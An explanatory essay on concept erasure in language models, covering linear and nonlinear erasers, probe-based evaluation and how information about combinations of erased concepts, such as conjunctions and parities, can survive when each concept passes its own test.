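# Why testing removed concepts one at a time can miss their combinations

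## How concepts are removed from a model and how probes check the removal

A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers at every layer of the network and computes its output from these lists. Each list is a *representation* of the text. A simple classifier can often predict the text's topic, or the gender of the person it describes, from a representation. Such labelled properties are called *concepts*, and *concept erasure* means changing the representations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept. Researchers do this for fairness, for instance to prevent a hiring tool from using an applicant's gender, and for interpretability, to see how the model's behaviour changes without a concept.

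Suppose an engineer erases two concepts. Concept A is that a text deals with viruses, and concept B is that it gives laboratory instructions. A classifier trained to find A in the edited representations does no better than guessing, and neither does a classifier trained to find B, so both removals pass their tests. Yet a classifier can sometimes, provably, still pick out the texts that deal with viruses *and* give laboratory instructions, even though this combination consists only of A and B. This is possible because each test measures only whether a classifier can find one of the concepts separately.

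### Probes and their scores

A *probe* is a classifier trained on stored representations, with the concept as the label, and scored on unseen texts. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can also detect curved patterns and products of coordinates. A *marginal probe* tests for one concept across the whole population and ignores every other concept. Marginal probes are the norm. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes that probing studies typically train one probe per concept and treat the concepts as independent.

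A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control, a second task in which each word gets a random label. If the probe also does well on that task, its success on the real concept is weak evidence that the model represents that concept. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model relies on the concept when it makes predictions.

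The simplest score for a probe is accuracy, which should be compared with the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. If A and B each hold for half of all texts, independently of each other, then "A and B" holds for a quarter of them, and a probe that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on how common the concept is. It is the probability that the probe scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two texts with the concept score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1, the probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.75.

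### Linear erasure

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an early and influential method for erasing a concept. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the direction the classifier used from the vectors. A new classifier can often still find the concept along another direction, so INLP repeats these steps until no linear classifier can. On GloVe, a standard table of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. This did not surprise Ravfogel and colleagues, who aimed only for *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess does.

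*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the loop with a formula. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, is based on the theorem that a representation linearly guards a concept if and only if all the concept's classes have the same mean vector. For a yes-or-no concept, the classes are the inputs that have it and the inputs that lack it.

To prove this, first suppose that the classes share a mean vector. A linear probe only weights and adds its inputs, so its average output over a class equals its output at the class's mean, and this average is the same for every class. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the individual outputs with their average cannot raise a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy usually used to train classifiers. Some constant guess therefore does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, the cross-entropy loss has a nonzero slope at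 the best constant guess, so a small change to the weights lowers the loss.

Equal means amount to zero covariance between every coordinate of the representation and the concept. An eraser therefore has to destroy the directions that covary with the concept, and LEACE does so while moving the representations as little as possible, in mean squared distance. Write X for the representation, C for the concept, Σ_XX for the covariance matrix of X and Σ_XC for the cross-covariance between X and C. The edited representation is

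r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

where W is the inverse square root of Σ_XX, W⁺ undoes W, and P projects onto the directions spanned by W Σ_XC. (If Σ_XX has no inverse, pseudo-inverses take over.) The formula works from right to left. It subtracts the mean and *whitens* the vector, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions. Then it picks out the part of the vector that lies along the covariance with the concept, undoes the whitening on that part, and subtracts the result from the original.

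Four equally likely inputs in two dimensions are enough to follow the arithmetic.

| Concept | Original | Whitened | Concept direction removed | Whitening undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (2, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | (1, 1) |
| yes | (0, −1) | (0.45, −1.34) | (−0.45, −0.89) | (−1, −1) |
| no | (0, 1) | (−0.45, 1.34) | (0.45, 0.89) | (1, 1) |
| no | (−2, −1) | (−1.34, −0.45) | (−0.45, −0.89) | (−1, −1) |

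Before the edit, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a linear probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first separates the classes perfectly. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the cross-covariance points along the first coordinate, so LEACE replaces the first coordinate with a copy of the second. This moves both class means to (0, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero would also equalise the means, but it would move the points by a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

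That saving matters more when the edited vectors go back into a frozen model than when someone retrains a linear classifier on them. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that two projections that destroy the same directions lead to identical predictions if the linear classifier is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE in a frozen model this way, using BERT, an older language model, with part of speech as the concept. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the concept readable above the majority baseline, whereas LEACE needed to delete only 17.

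In the four-point example, nothing remains of the concept because the two classes end up on the same two points. But the theorem guarantees only that the two classes have equal means. For example, a representation could be a single number, equal to +2 or −2 when the concept is present and to +1 or −1 when it is absent, with all four values equally likely. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and a probe that squares the number recovers the concept every time.

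In the same toy case, "no better than a constant guess" is false for accuracy. A linear rule with a threshold at 1.5 sorts 75% of the inputs correctly, against 50% for guessing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. AUROC can also exceed chance when the means are equal. For example, it is 0.9 if inputs with the concept sit at +1 nine times in ten and at −9 otherwise, while all the others sit at 0. These are constructed cases, and no one has published them as findings about real models. In practice, investigators fit linear probes by minimising a convex loss, and after LEACE such a probe predicts a constant, apart from sampling error.

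### What a passed test can claim

"The concept is gone" can mean that a linear probe fails to predict the concept, that a particular nonlinear probe fails, or that the representation is statistically independent of the concept. LEACE provably makes all linear probes fail on the data it is fitted to. When a nonlinear probe fails, the result applies only to that probe, given its size, training and sample. If the representation were independent of the concept, every possible probe would fail.

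Mutual information puts a number on the distance from independence. For an edited representation X′ and a concept C,

I(X′; C) = Σ p(x′, c) log₂ [ p(x′, c) / ( p(x′) p(c) ) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of values. The quantity is zero exactly when X′ and C are independent. Equivalently, it is the drop in uncertainty about C, in bits, that comes from seeing X′. In the example with ±2 and ±1 it equals one full bit, all there is to know about an evenly split yes-or-no concept, even though the representation is linearly guarded.

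*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between X′ and C, and shows that X′ can then keep at most H(X | C) bits of information about the original X. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. The paper assumes an idealised setting with finitely many possible representations, none of which occurs under two different values of the concept. Each representation therefore determines C, so the maximum equals H(X) − H(C), and perfectly erasing an evenly split yes-or-no concept removes at least one bit. The four-point example reaches this maximum, since it starts with the two bits needed to identify one point among four and ends with one.

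When the classes have the same distribution up to a relabelling of their points, the paper's erasure functions keep as much of the other information as possible. When the distributions differ, erasure can still be perfect, but it removes more of the other information. Applying the method to real embeddings also requires estimating these distributions from samples, which weakens the guarantee.

Independence may also be more than safety requires. Belrose and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form, so the mutual information between them would be high but no feasible computation could extract the concept. For the same reason, they conjecture that without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no tractable edit can hide a concept from a general nonlinear adversary and leave the rest intact.

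### How nonlinear erasers are tested

Researchers have since tried to get close anyway. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train an encoder to minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). LEACE removes the covariance between the raw coordinates and the concept, whereas HSIC adds up squared covariances between flexible nonlinear functions of both. With suitable functions, its true value is zero only if the two are independent. However, training uses only an estimate from a finite sample and stops somewhere above zero.

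Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, combine an HSIC penalty with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a representation and then rebuilds it. Their decoder receives the concept as a separate input, so the compressed code does not have to contain it. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is truly independent of the concept, the method removes the concept and nothing else, but they state that training may not meet these conditions.

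Their evaluation is among the more thorough. They trained the main probe, an MLP with five hidden layers, three times from different starting points and took the highest of the three accuracies as the leakage. Because a single kind of probe may miss some of the remaining information, they also tested the erased representations with a four-layer MLP, a support vector machine with a radial kernel (which draws curved boundaries) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar examples). The data were short biographies, with gender as the erased concept, and two collections of tweets, with race as the erased concept and dialect as a proxy for it.

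| Accuracy at predicting the erased concept | Biographies (gender) | Tweets, mention task (race) | Tweets, sentiment task (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer MLP | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the mention task, the MLP scores less than three points above the baseline, while the nearest-neighbour classifier scores more than seven points above it. An evaluator who used only the MLP would have concluded that the erasure was nearly complete.

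Simai and colleagues then tested independence directly. They computed HSIC on held-out data, shuffled the concept labels 500 times, and checked whether the real value was significantly higher than the shuffled values at the 5% level. With samples of 1,000 texts, the test never rejected independence in 20 tries. With samples of 5,000, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 tries on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data, where chance alone would produce about one. A trace of the concept therefore remained, but the smaller samples were not large enough to detect it. On the sentiment data, every probe stayed within about a point of the baseline despite this trace, so a failed probe does not prove independence.

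Other scores can rank the same erasure methods differently. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that gives the classes matching distributions. They report both probe accuracy and description length, which measures how hard the concept is for a probe to learn. On the biographies, one version of their method reduced probe accuracy on gender to 54.1%, compared with 56.4% and 58.8% for two earlier erasers, but description length ranked the three in the opposite order.

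*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 119 settings: three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety) in each of 13 language models, and 40 facial attributes in an image model, each under two sets of controls. In the language models, a new MLP probe trained after LEACE still scored about 18 points above the majority baseline on average. Their strongest method lowered accuracy on other concepts by no more than three points in 37 of the 39 language-model settings. Across those 37, the probe's average excess over the baseline was zero, and in 32 its score was within half a point of the baseline. Avitan and colleagues add that such scores, measured under a fixed protocol, do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

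Each of the 119 settings erases a single concept and probes for that same concept. The image experiments also score other attributes, but only to check that the edit has not damaged them. Simai and colleagues likewise erase one concept per dataset, either gender or race. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest erasing several concepts together by adding up one loss per concept. This sum reaches its minimum when the distributions match for each concept taken alone, and it contains no term for any combination of concepts.

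As early as 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues warned that a probe might fail to detect gender across a whole dataset but still detect it among the nurses alone. They therefore trained each round's classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession.

### Erasure is not unlearning

Most of these methods are what Akbari and colleagues call post-hoc, meaning that they alter the model's representations but not its weights, even when the edit is applied at every layer. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information at each layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, as it processed text. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on part of speech, and because its weights are unchanged, turning off the edit restores that information.

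*Unlearning* means changing the trained model itself, usually by further training its weights, so that it no longer has or shows chosen knowledge. Developers commonly judge it by the model's answers, for example on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Unlearning and erasure can each succeed without the other. A model may refuse or fail every question while a probe still finds the subject in its representations. An eraser may also hide from every probe that a text is about viruses, without changing what the weights store about how viruses replicate. Some erasers do fine-tune the model, as unlearning usually does, but they still target a label that a classifier could predict from the representation, and a single label doesn't capture a body of knowledge.

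## Why combinations can survive when each concept is gone

Three quantities determine whether a text has both concept A and concept B, and single-concept tests cover only two of them. Let a = +1 if the text has concept A and a = −1 if it lacks it, and define b in the same way for B. The product ab is then +1 for texts with both concepts or neither, and −1 for texts with exactly one. It encodes the *parity* (XOR) of the two concepts. Let 1[A and B] equal 1 for texts with both concepts and 0 for all others. Then

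1[A and B] = (1 + a + b + ab) / 4

Checking the four *cells*, meaning the four possible combinations of values, is enough to prove this.

| Cell | a | b | ab | 1 + a + b + ab | Divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 1 |
| Only A | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The identity is a small case of a general theorem. As the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove, every function of n variables that take the values +1 and −1 is a weighted sum of products of those variables, and the weights are unique. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) bases the proof on the fact that any two different products are uncorrelated when all cells are equally likely. Uniqueness is the important part here, because it means that no formula in a and b alone can replace the ab term. (*Probabilistic Stability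 Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the same conjunction as its example but codes a present concept as −1, which flips the signs of a and b in the formula.)

### When a linear probe can find the conjunction

Covariances add up term by term, and a constant has no covariance with anything. For a representation X, the identity therefore gives

Cov(X, 1[A and B]) = ( Cov(X, a) + Cov(X, b) + Cov(X, ab) ) / 4

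If X linearly guards both concepts, its covariances with a and b are zero, and its covariance with the conjunction is one quarter of its covariance with ab. This holds however common the concepts are and however strongly they are associated. The equal-means theorem from *LEACE* applies to any yes-or-no label, including "A and B", so a linear probe for the conjunction can beat a constant guess, in a convex loss, if and only if Cov(X, ab) is not zero. The other three combinations have the same covariance with X, up to sign. For example, "A without B" equals (1 + a − b − ab)/4.

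Fitting LEACE to A and B together deletes the directions Cov(X, a) and Cov(X, b), along with every linear combination of the two. Any other covariance stays nonzero after the edit. The conjunction therefore stays linearly readable unless the original Cov(X, ab) was a linear combination of Cov(X, a) and Cov(X, b). *LEACE* does not state or test this corollary of the theorem.

Suppose a representation has three coordinates, a, b and ab, and the concepts are independent and each present in half of all texts. LEACE sets the first two coordinates to zero and leaves the third unchanged. A real representation has thousands of coordinates, so Cov(X, ab) can easily lie outside the span of the two deleted directions. It could also be zero before erasure, in which case there is no linear leak.

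### A representation that keeps only the parity

In the three-coordinate example, the edited representation amounts to the single number X = ab. Whatever the value of a, b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so X is too. X is therefore independent of A, and by the same argument of B. Each erasure is perfect in the sense of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, and no probe can predict either concept from X better than chance.

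In *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy*, Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz (2019) use the same XOR of two fair coins to show that a variable can be independent of each part of a dataset without being independent of the whole. They consider this useful because it lets someone publish a fact about a dataset without exposing any single record. In concept erasure, the same property is a problem because information about a combination of concepts can remain after each concept has been removed.

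Without knowing X, the chance that a text has both concepts is 1/4. If X = +1, the text has both or neither, with equal probability, so the chance rises to 1/2. If X = −1, the text has exactly one concept, so the chance falls to 0. How large this change appears depends heavily on the score used to measure it.

| Score for detecting "A and B" | Without X | With X |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 75% | 75% |
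| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.811 bits | 0.5 bits |

The chance of the conjunction is at most one half for either value of X, so no rule based on X can beat the 75% accuracy of always answering "no". An evaluator who reports only accuracy will therefore miss the conjunction. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives that a rule accepts and the share of negatives that it rejects. Answering "yes" whenever X = +1 accepts every text with both concepts and rejects two thirds of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 5/6. The AUROC is also 5/6. A text with both concepts always has X = +1, so it outranks the two thirds of other texts that have X = −1 and ties with the remaining third. Ties count as half, which gives 2/3 + 1/6.

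Before X is known, the uncertainty about the conjunction is 0.811 bits, the entropy of an event with probability 1/4. Half the time, X leaves an even chance that the conjunction is true, which is one bit of uncertainty. The rest of the time it leaves no uncertainty, so the average remaining is 0.5 bits. X therefore provides 0.311 bits of information about the conjunction. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through this case and show that no variable independent of each concept can provide more.

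Their argument starts from the fact that any value of such a variable must leave the chance of A at 1/2 and the chance of B at 1/2. This leaves only one free number, t, the chance of having both concepts. The chance of having neither must also be t, and the chances of having only A and only B must each be 1/2 − t. Across all values of the variable, t must average 1/4. The remaining uncertainty is lowest when t takes only its extreme values, 0 and 1/2, as it does for the parity. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) give a more general result for two fair, independent bits in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*. For any target one wants to predict from the two bits, no variable that hides each bit is more informative than their XOR.

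For comparison, *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) calculates that knowing A also provides 0.311 bits about "A and B". An eraser that hides both concepts but keeps their parity therefore reveals as much about the conjunction as one that leaves A untouched. The paper also subtracts 0.311 twice from the total of 0.811 bits to get 0.189 bits of "synergy" for the two inputs. This figure is a share of the total information and doesn't limit how much an erased representation can leak.

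### The base-rate ceiling

If a representation is independent of each concept, it can't give the conjunction away completely unless both concepts are present in every text. For every value x of the representation,

P(A and B | X = x) ≤ P(A | X = x) = P(A)

The inequality holds because every text with both concepts has A, and the equality follows from the definition of independence. The same argument works for B, so the chance of the conjunction cannot exceed the smaller of the two base rates. In the parity example, the chance reaches this limit, which is 1/2.

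The ceiling also makes accuracy useless for detecting the conjunction when either concept occurs in at most half of all texts. No value of X can then raise the chance of the conjunction above one half, so no probe can be more accurate than always answering "no". Most concepts anyone would want to remove meet this condition.

When concepts are rare, the ceiling still allows a lot of information about their combination to survive. Rosas and colleagues give a formula for the most revealing variable that hides each of two yes-or-no concepts, whatever their base rates. For two independent concepts, each present in 1% of texts, the formula describes a flag on 1% of texts. In a million texts, it would work out as follows.

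| Cell | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 9,900 |
| Only B | 0 | 9,900 |
| Neither | 9,900 | 970,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |

Concept A occurs in 1% of the 10,000 flagged texts and 1% of the other 990,000, and so does concept B, so the flag is useless for predicting either one. But all 100 texts that contain both concepts are flagged, so the chance of finding both is one in 100 among flagged texts, compared with one in 10,000 overall. For detecting the combination, the flag's AUROC is 0.995, since fewer than 1% of the texts without both concepts are flagged, but the best possible accuracy is 99.99% with or without the flag. Someone filtering by the flag would still have to sort through 99 harmless texts for each one they wanted, but they would start with 10,000 candidates instead of a million.

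The possible leak gets smaller as the concepts become more strongly associated. If half of all texts with A also have B, the conjunction occurs in 0.5% of texts, and its chance can at most double before reaching the 1% ceiling. If A never occurs without B, the conjunction occurs exactly when A does, so hiding A hides the conjunction too. Rosas and colleagues computed the same trend for two evenly split bits. As the correlation between the bits increases, a variable that hides each bit can provide a smaller share of the information about their conjunction.

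Rassouli and colleagues prove a second ceiling, in bits, which covers any property W of the two concepts. The representation cannot provide more information about W than B provides to someone who already knows A. A short proof runs

I(X; W) ≤ I(X; W, A) = I(X; A) + I(X; W | A) = I(X; W | A) ≤ I(B; W | A)

The first inequality holds because adding A to W cannot reduce the information. I(X; A) is zero because X is independent of A. The last step holds because W depends only on B once A is fixed. Swapping A and B gives a second bound of the same form, and the smaller of the two applies. For the conjunction of two evenly split, independent concepts, both bounds are 0.5 bits, above the true maximum of 0.311 bits. For their parity, both bounds are one bit, which X = ab reaches.

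### Why linear guardedness gives no such ceiling

The proof of the base-rate ceiling requires the chance of A to be the same at every value of X. Linear guardedness requires only the much weaker condition that X has the same mean in texts with and without A. For the two independent 1% concepts, for example, X could be a single number that equals 9,801 for texts with both concepts, −99 for texts with exactly one, and 1 for texts with neither.

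Among texts with A, 1% have the value 9,801 and 99% have the value −99, so the mean is 98.01 − 98.01 = 0. Among texts without A, 1% have the value −99 and 99% have the value 1, so the mean is −0.99 + 0.99 = 0. The same is true for B. X therefore linearly guards both concepts, and LEACE leaves it unchanged. Yet a linear probe for the conjunction makes no mistakes, because any threshold between 1 and 9,801 separates the one text in 10,000 that has both concepts from the rest.

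When X linearly guards both concepts, each cell's covariance with X is either v or −v, where v is the covariance with the conjunction. A cell's covariance also equals its probability p times the gap between its mean and the overall mean, so that gap must be v/p or −v/p. The rarer the cell, the further its mean can lie from the overall mean. In the example, v is 0.9801 and p is 0.0001 for texts with both concepts, which puts those texts at 9,801. If the concepts are independent and evenly split, all four cells are equally common, and texts with both concepts must have the same mean as texts with neither. A linear probe then gives those two groups the same average score, so it can't separate them completely.

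A nonlinear probe for A alone would expose the problem in the 1% example, because half the texts at the value −99 have A and none at the value 1 do. The example is constructed, and nobody has reported a trained model with such a representation. It does show that the failure of two linear probes implies no limit on how well a third linear probe can find the conjunction.

### Four ways for a pair to leak

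So far "the combination leaks" has mostly meant that a probe can find "A and B". An evaluator might equally ask whether the parity is readable, whether A is readable for someone who already knows B, or whether the exact cell is. The chain rule of information connects the last two of these:

I(X; A, B) = I(X; A) + I(X; B | A)

The left side is the information X carries about the exact cell. On the right, I(X; A) is the information a marginal probe for A tests for, and I(X; B | A) is *conditional leakage*, the information X carries about one concept among texts that share the value of the other. The rule also holds with A and B exchanged. If X is independent of each concept, I(X; A) and I(X; B) are both zero, and everything X reveals about the cell is conditional leakage, which is one full bit in the parity example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) uses the same XOR to show that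 even an eraser that achieves complete independence from a sensitive attribute can leave that attribute exposed to anyone who knows the other bit.

When X is fully independent of each concept, the four questions have either all yes or all no answers. If t is the chance of having both concepts at a given value of X, the chance of having exactly one is P(A) + P(B) − 2t, and the chance of A among texts with B is t/P(B). These chances change with X exactly when t does.

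However, the size of the leak depends heavily on the question. The table shows what share of the initial uncertainty X removes in the two examples where X is independent of each concept.

| Question | Parity of two evenly split concepts | Flag for two 1% concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text have A and B? | 38% | 45% |
| Does it have exactly one of them? | 100% | 0.2% |
| Does it have A, for someone who knows B? | 100% | 1.2% |
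| Which of the four cells is it in? | 50% | 0.6% |

A probe for the parity would be perfect in one example and nearly worthless in the other. The 1.2% is also an average, so it doesn't show the worst case. Of the 10,000 texts with B, the flag marks exactly the 100 that also have A. If B stands for laboratory instructions and A for viruses, a person who already knows that a text gives laboratory instructions can tell from the flag with certainty whether it deals with viruses. The base-rate ceiling on what X reveals about the conjunction applies only to someone who starts with no information about the text. The whole leak is less than a thousandth of a bit per text, because texts with either concept are so rare.

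When erasure is imperfect, the yes-or-no answers can also differ. Suppose concepts A and B are independent and each is present in half of the texts. A yes-or-no representation is "yes" for half of the texts with both concepts, three quarters of those with exactly one, and none of those with neither. The chance that a text has both concepts is then 1/4 whether the representation is "yes" or "no", so no probe can find "A and B". But a "yes" raises the chance that the text has exactly one concept from 1/2 to 3/4, and the chance that it has A from 1/2 to 5/8. A clean result for the conjunction therefore doesn't replace testing each concept separately.

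Independence from the exact cell is the strictest of the four conditions and implies all the others. *InfoFair* (2021), a paper on fairness across several sensitive attributes at once, proves that a result independent of all the attributes together is also independent of every subset of them. Such a result is also independent of the conjunction and the parity, because the cell determines both.

### Three concepts

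Checking the exact cell of every pair would catch each leak described so far, but it can miss a leak that involves three concepts. For example, X could equal abc, where c codes a third concept C and all three concepts are independent and evenly split. For any fixed values of a and b, X is equally likely to be +1 or −1 because c is. X is therefore independent of A and B taken together, so even someone who knows A can't use X to learn anything about B. The same holds for the other two pairs, so every probe for a single concept fails, as does every probe for the conjunction, parity or cell of any pair.

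Even so, X carries information about the triple. It equals +1 in four of the eight cells, namely when the text has all three concepts or exactly one. The chance of all three is 1/8 without X, 1/4 when X = +1 and 0 when X = −1. The AUROC for detecting all three is 11/14, or about 0.79, and X provides 0.138 bits about them, while the best accuracy stays at 87.5%. Anyone who knows two of the concepts can work out the third with certainty. The identity for three concepts has eight terms:

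1[A and B and C] = (1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc) / 8

A linear probe can find the triple through any of the last seven terms. If X has no covariance with the single concepts or with the products of two, its covariance with the triple is one eighth of Cov(X, abc), which no test on pairs measures. The construction extends to any number of concepts. The product of k independent, evenly split concepts is independent of every group of k − 1 of them, but a product of +1 still doubles the chance that a text has all k.

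Rosas and colleagues show how much information such schemes can hold. With ten independent, evenly split binary concepts, a representation can consist of the parity of the first and second, the parity of the second and third, and so on up to the ninth and tenth. This representation is independent of each concept, yet it contains nine of the ten bits needed to specify all ten. Anyone who has it and learns one concept can work out the other nine. Testing pairs of concepts would detect this scheme. But Rosas and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed group size, a variable can be independent of every group of that size and still hold a share of the total information that approaches 100% as the number of concepts grows. They assume only that each concept has a limited number of values and that the total uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of concepts.

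These results concern what a representation could hold. Rosas and colleagues also found the same pattern in simulations without exact parities. They generated random systems of two-valued variables in which a target depended on the other variables only through products of k of them, with randomly drawn strengths. When k was three, nearly all the information about the target could pass through a variable that was independent of every pair.

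## Whether language models encode combinations of concepts

After LEACE has removed two concepts, a linear probe can find their combination only if the original representation covaried with the product ab. A trained model need not have such an interaction feature. For example, it could add one vector for A and another for B to its representation, without a separate direction for the product.

### The Llama-2 experiment

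In January 2024 the researcher Sam Marks tried to disprove a suggestion that language models encode the XOR of concepts even when it has no obvious use, but ended up supporting it. Marks used 1,500 short statements that place a city in a country, some true and some false, along with 1,500 negated ones. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". The three concepts were has_alice, has_not (the statement contains "not") and label (the statement is true). Marks took the representations from layer 14 of Meta's Llama-2-13B, at the full stop ending each statement.

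Linear probes for the XORs of these concepts were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate on held-out statements. The result for has_alice XOR has_not was surprising, because a model has no obvious need to represent whether exactly one of the two is true.

A probe can score 75% on the XOR of concepts A and B without any interaction feature, if the four combinations of present and absent are equally common. When A and B are both linearly readable, the probe can add the two signals and answer "yes" if either concept is present. This OR rule is wrong only for texts with both concepts, so only a score above 75% is evidence of an interaction.

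As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which erases what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. The probes could still detect has_alice and has_not because each word still had its own fixed vector, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. The interaction feature in the original model therefore seems to depend on training.

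In the variant most relevant to concept erasure, Marks first removed has_not by subtracting the mean of the negated statements from each negated statement, and did the same for the others. Both classes then had a mean of zero, so has_not was linearly guarded, but a probe could still read has_alice XOR has_not. The OR rule can't explain this, because with has_not unreadable, has_alice alone predicts the XOR only half the time.

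This shows that an interaction can survive the linear removal of *one* of its components. Marks left has_alice in place, so the experiment did not test what happens when both are gone. Some algebra suggests the answer for this kind of balanced design. The mean representation of each cell can always be written as

μ + αa + βb + γab

where μ, α, β and γ are vectors. If all four cells are equally common, centring on B subtracts μ + βb, and then centring on A subtracts αa. The term γab remains. LEACE would do more damage, because it would also delete any part of γ that lies in the span of α and β. Marks did not test this prediction.

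### Sample size and replications

The probes had about 2,400 training statements and 5,120 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, so only the held-out scores are informative. But those scores were also flawed, because true and false statements about each country were balanced in the full dataset. If the training set happened to contain more true than false statements about India, the test set contained more false than true ones. Marks suggested that this is why some scores in the shuffled model fell below 50%.

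A bias of this kind lowers test scores, so it is unlikely to explain near-perfect ones. But it might have lowered the XOR score in the shuffled model, which would make that control look more convincing than it was. Marks repeated the comparison on 10,000 other inputs as a sanity check, and concluded that a deeper test would need concepts not tied to single words.

Others had less success. One commenter combined has_alice with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, using 100,000 reviews and an unnamed internal model. Probes for the two individual concepts exceeded 90% accuracy, but a probe for their XOR reached at most 75%, about what the OR rule would give. The commenter reported low confidence in the result. Another group tried Pythia-70M, a very small model, and beat 75% only in the last layer at one checkpoint during training.

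### How a network could come to encode a parity

A probe can find the XOR of two concepts even if the network doesn't compute it. By the conjunction identity, ab equals 4·1[A and B] − 1 − a − b, so if A, B and "A and B" each have an accurate linear readout, the XOR of A and B, which ab represents, has one too.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a single layer could make the AND of every pair of concepts linearly readable. Using one neuron per pair would require 4,950 neurons for 100 concepts. The paper proves that far fewer are enough when there are many concepts but each input has only a few. Even random weights work if the layer is wide enough.

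In one group of neurons, the weights for A and B have the same sign, and in the other group the signs differ. If only one of the concepts is present, both groups respond equally on average. If both are present, the two weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so the wider spread of inputs in the first group gives it a higher average output. The difference in average output between the groups therefore indicates that A and B are both present.

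Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's result, in which case the XOR might be readable without the model using it. But the XOR did not appear in the shuffled model, which also had random weights. A small experiment with random networks by another commenter may reconcile these results. It found XORs only when the input contained many copies of each concept. Trained models may have this redundancy and shuffling could destroy it, but this is still a guess.

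Their paper also contains a contrary result. If a linear probe separates the texts with A from those without it by only a thin margin, and another probe does the same for B, there may be no layer that makes "A and B" linearly readable, even though both probes succeed.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a toy network with 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. Each of a neuron's weights took one of two values, such as 0.1 or −0.25. This gives four kinds of neuron for any two inputs A and B. If each neuron also adds 0.05 and the other inputs are ignored, the neurons' outputs are as follows.

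| Weights for A and B | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0, 1, which is the AND. Other weightings of the same rows give the XOR, or any other function of A and B. So a layer trained only to compute ANDs also makes XORs readable. When ten or more inputs were on at once, training began to produce worse solutions, some of which only added up the inputs.

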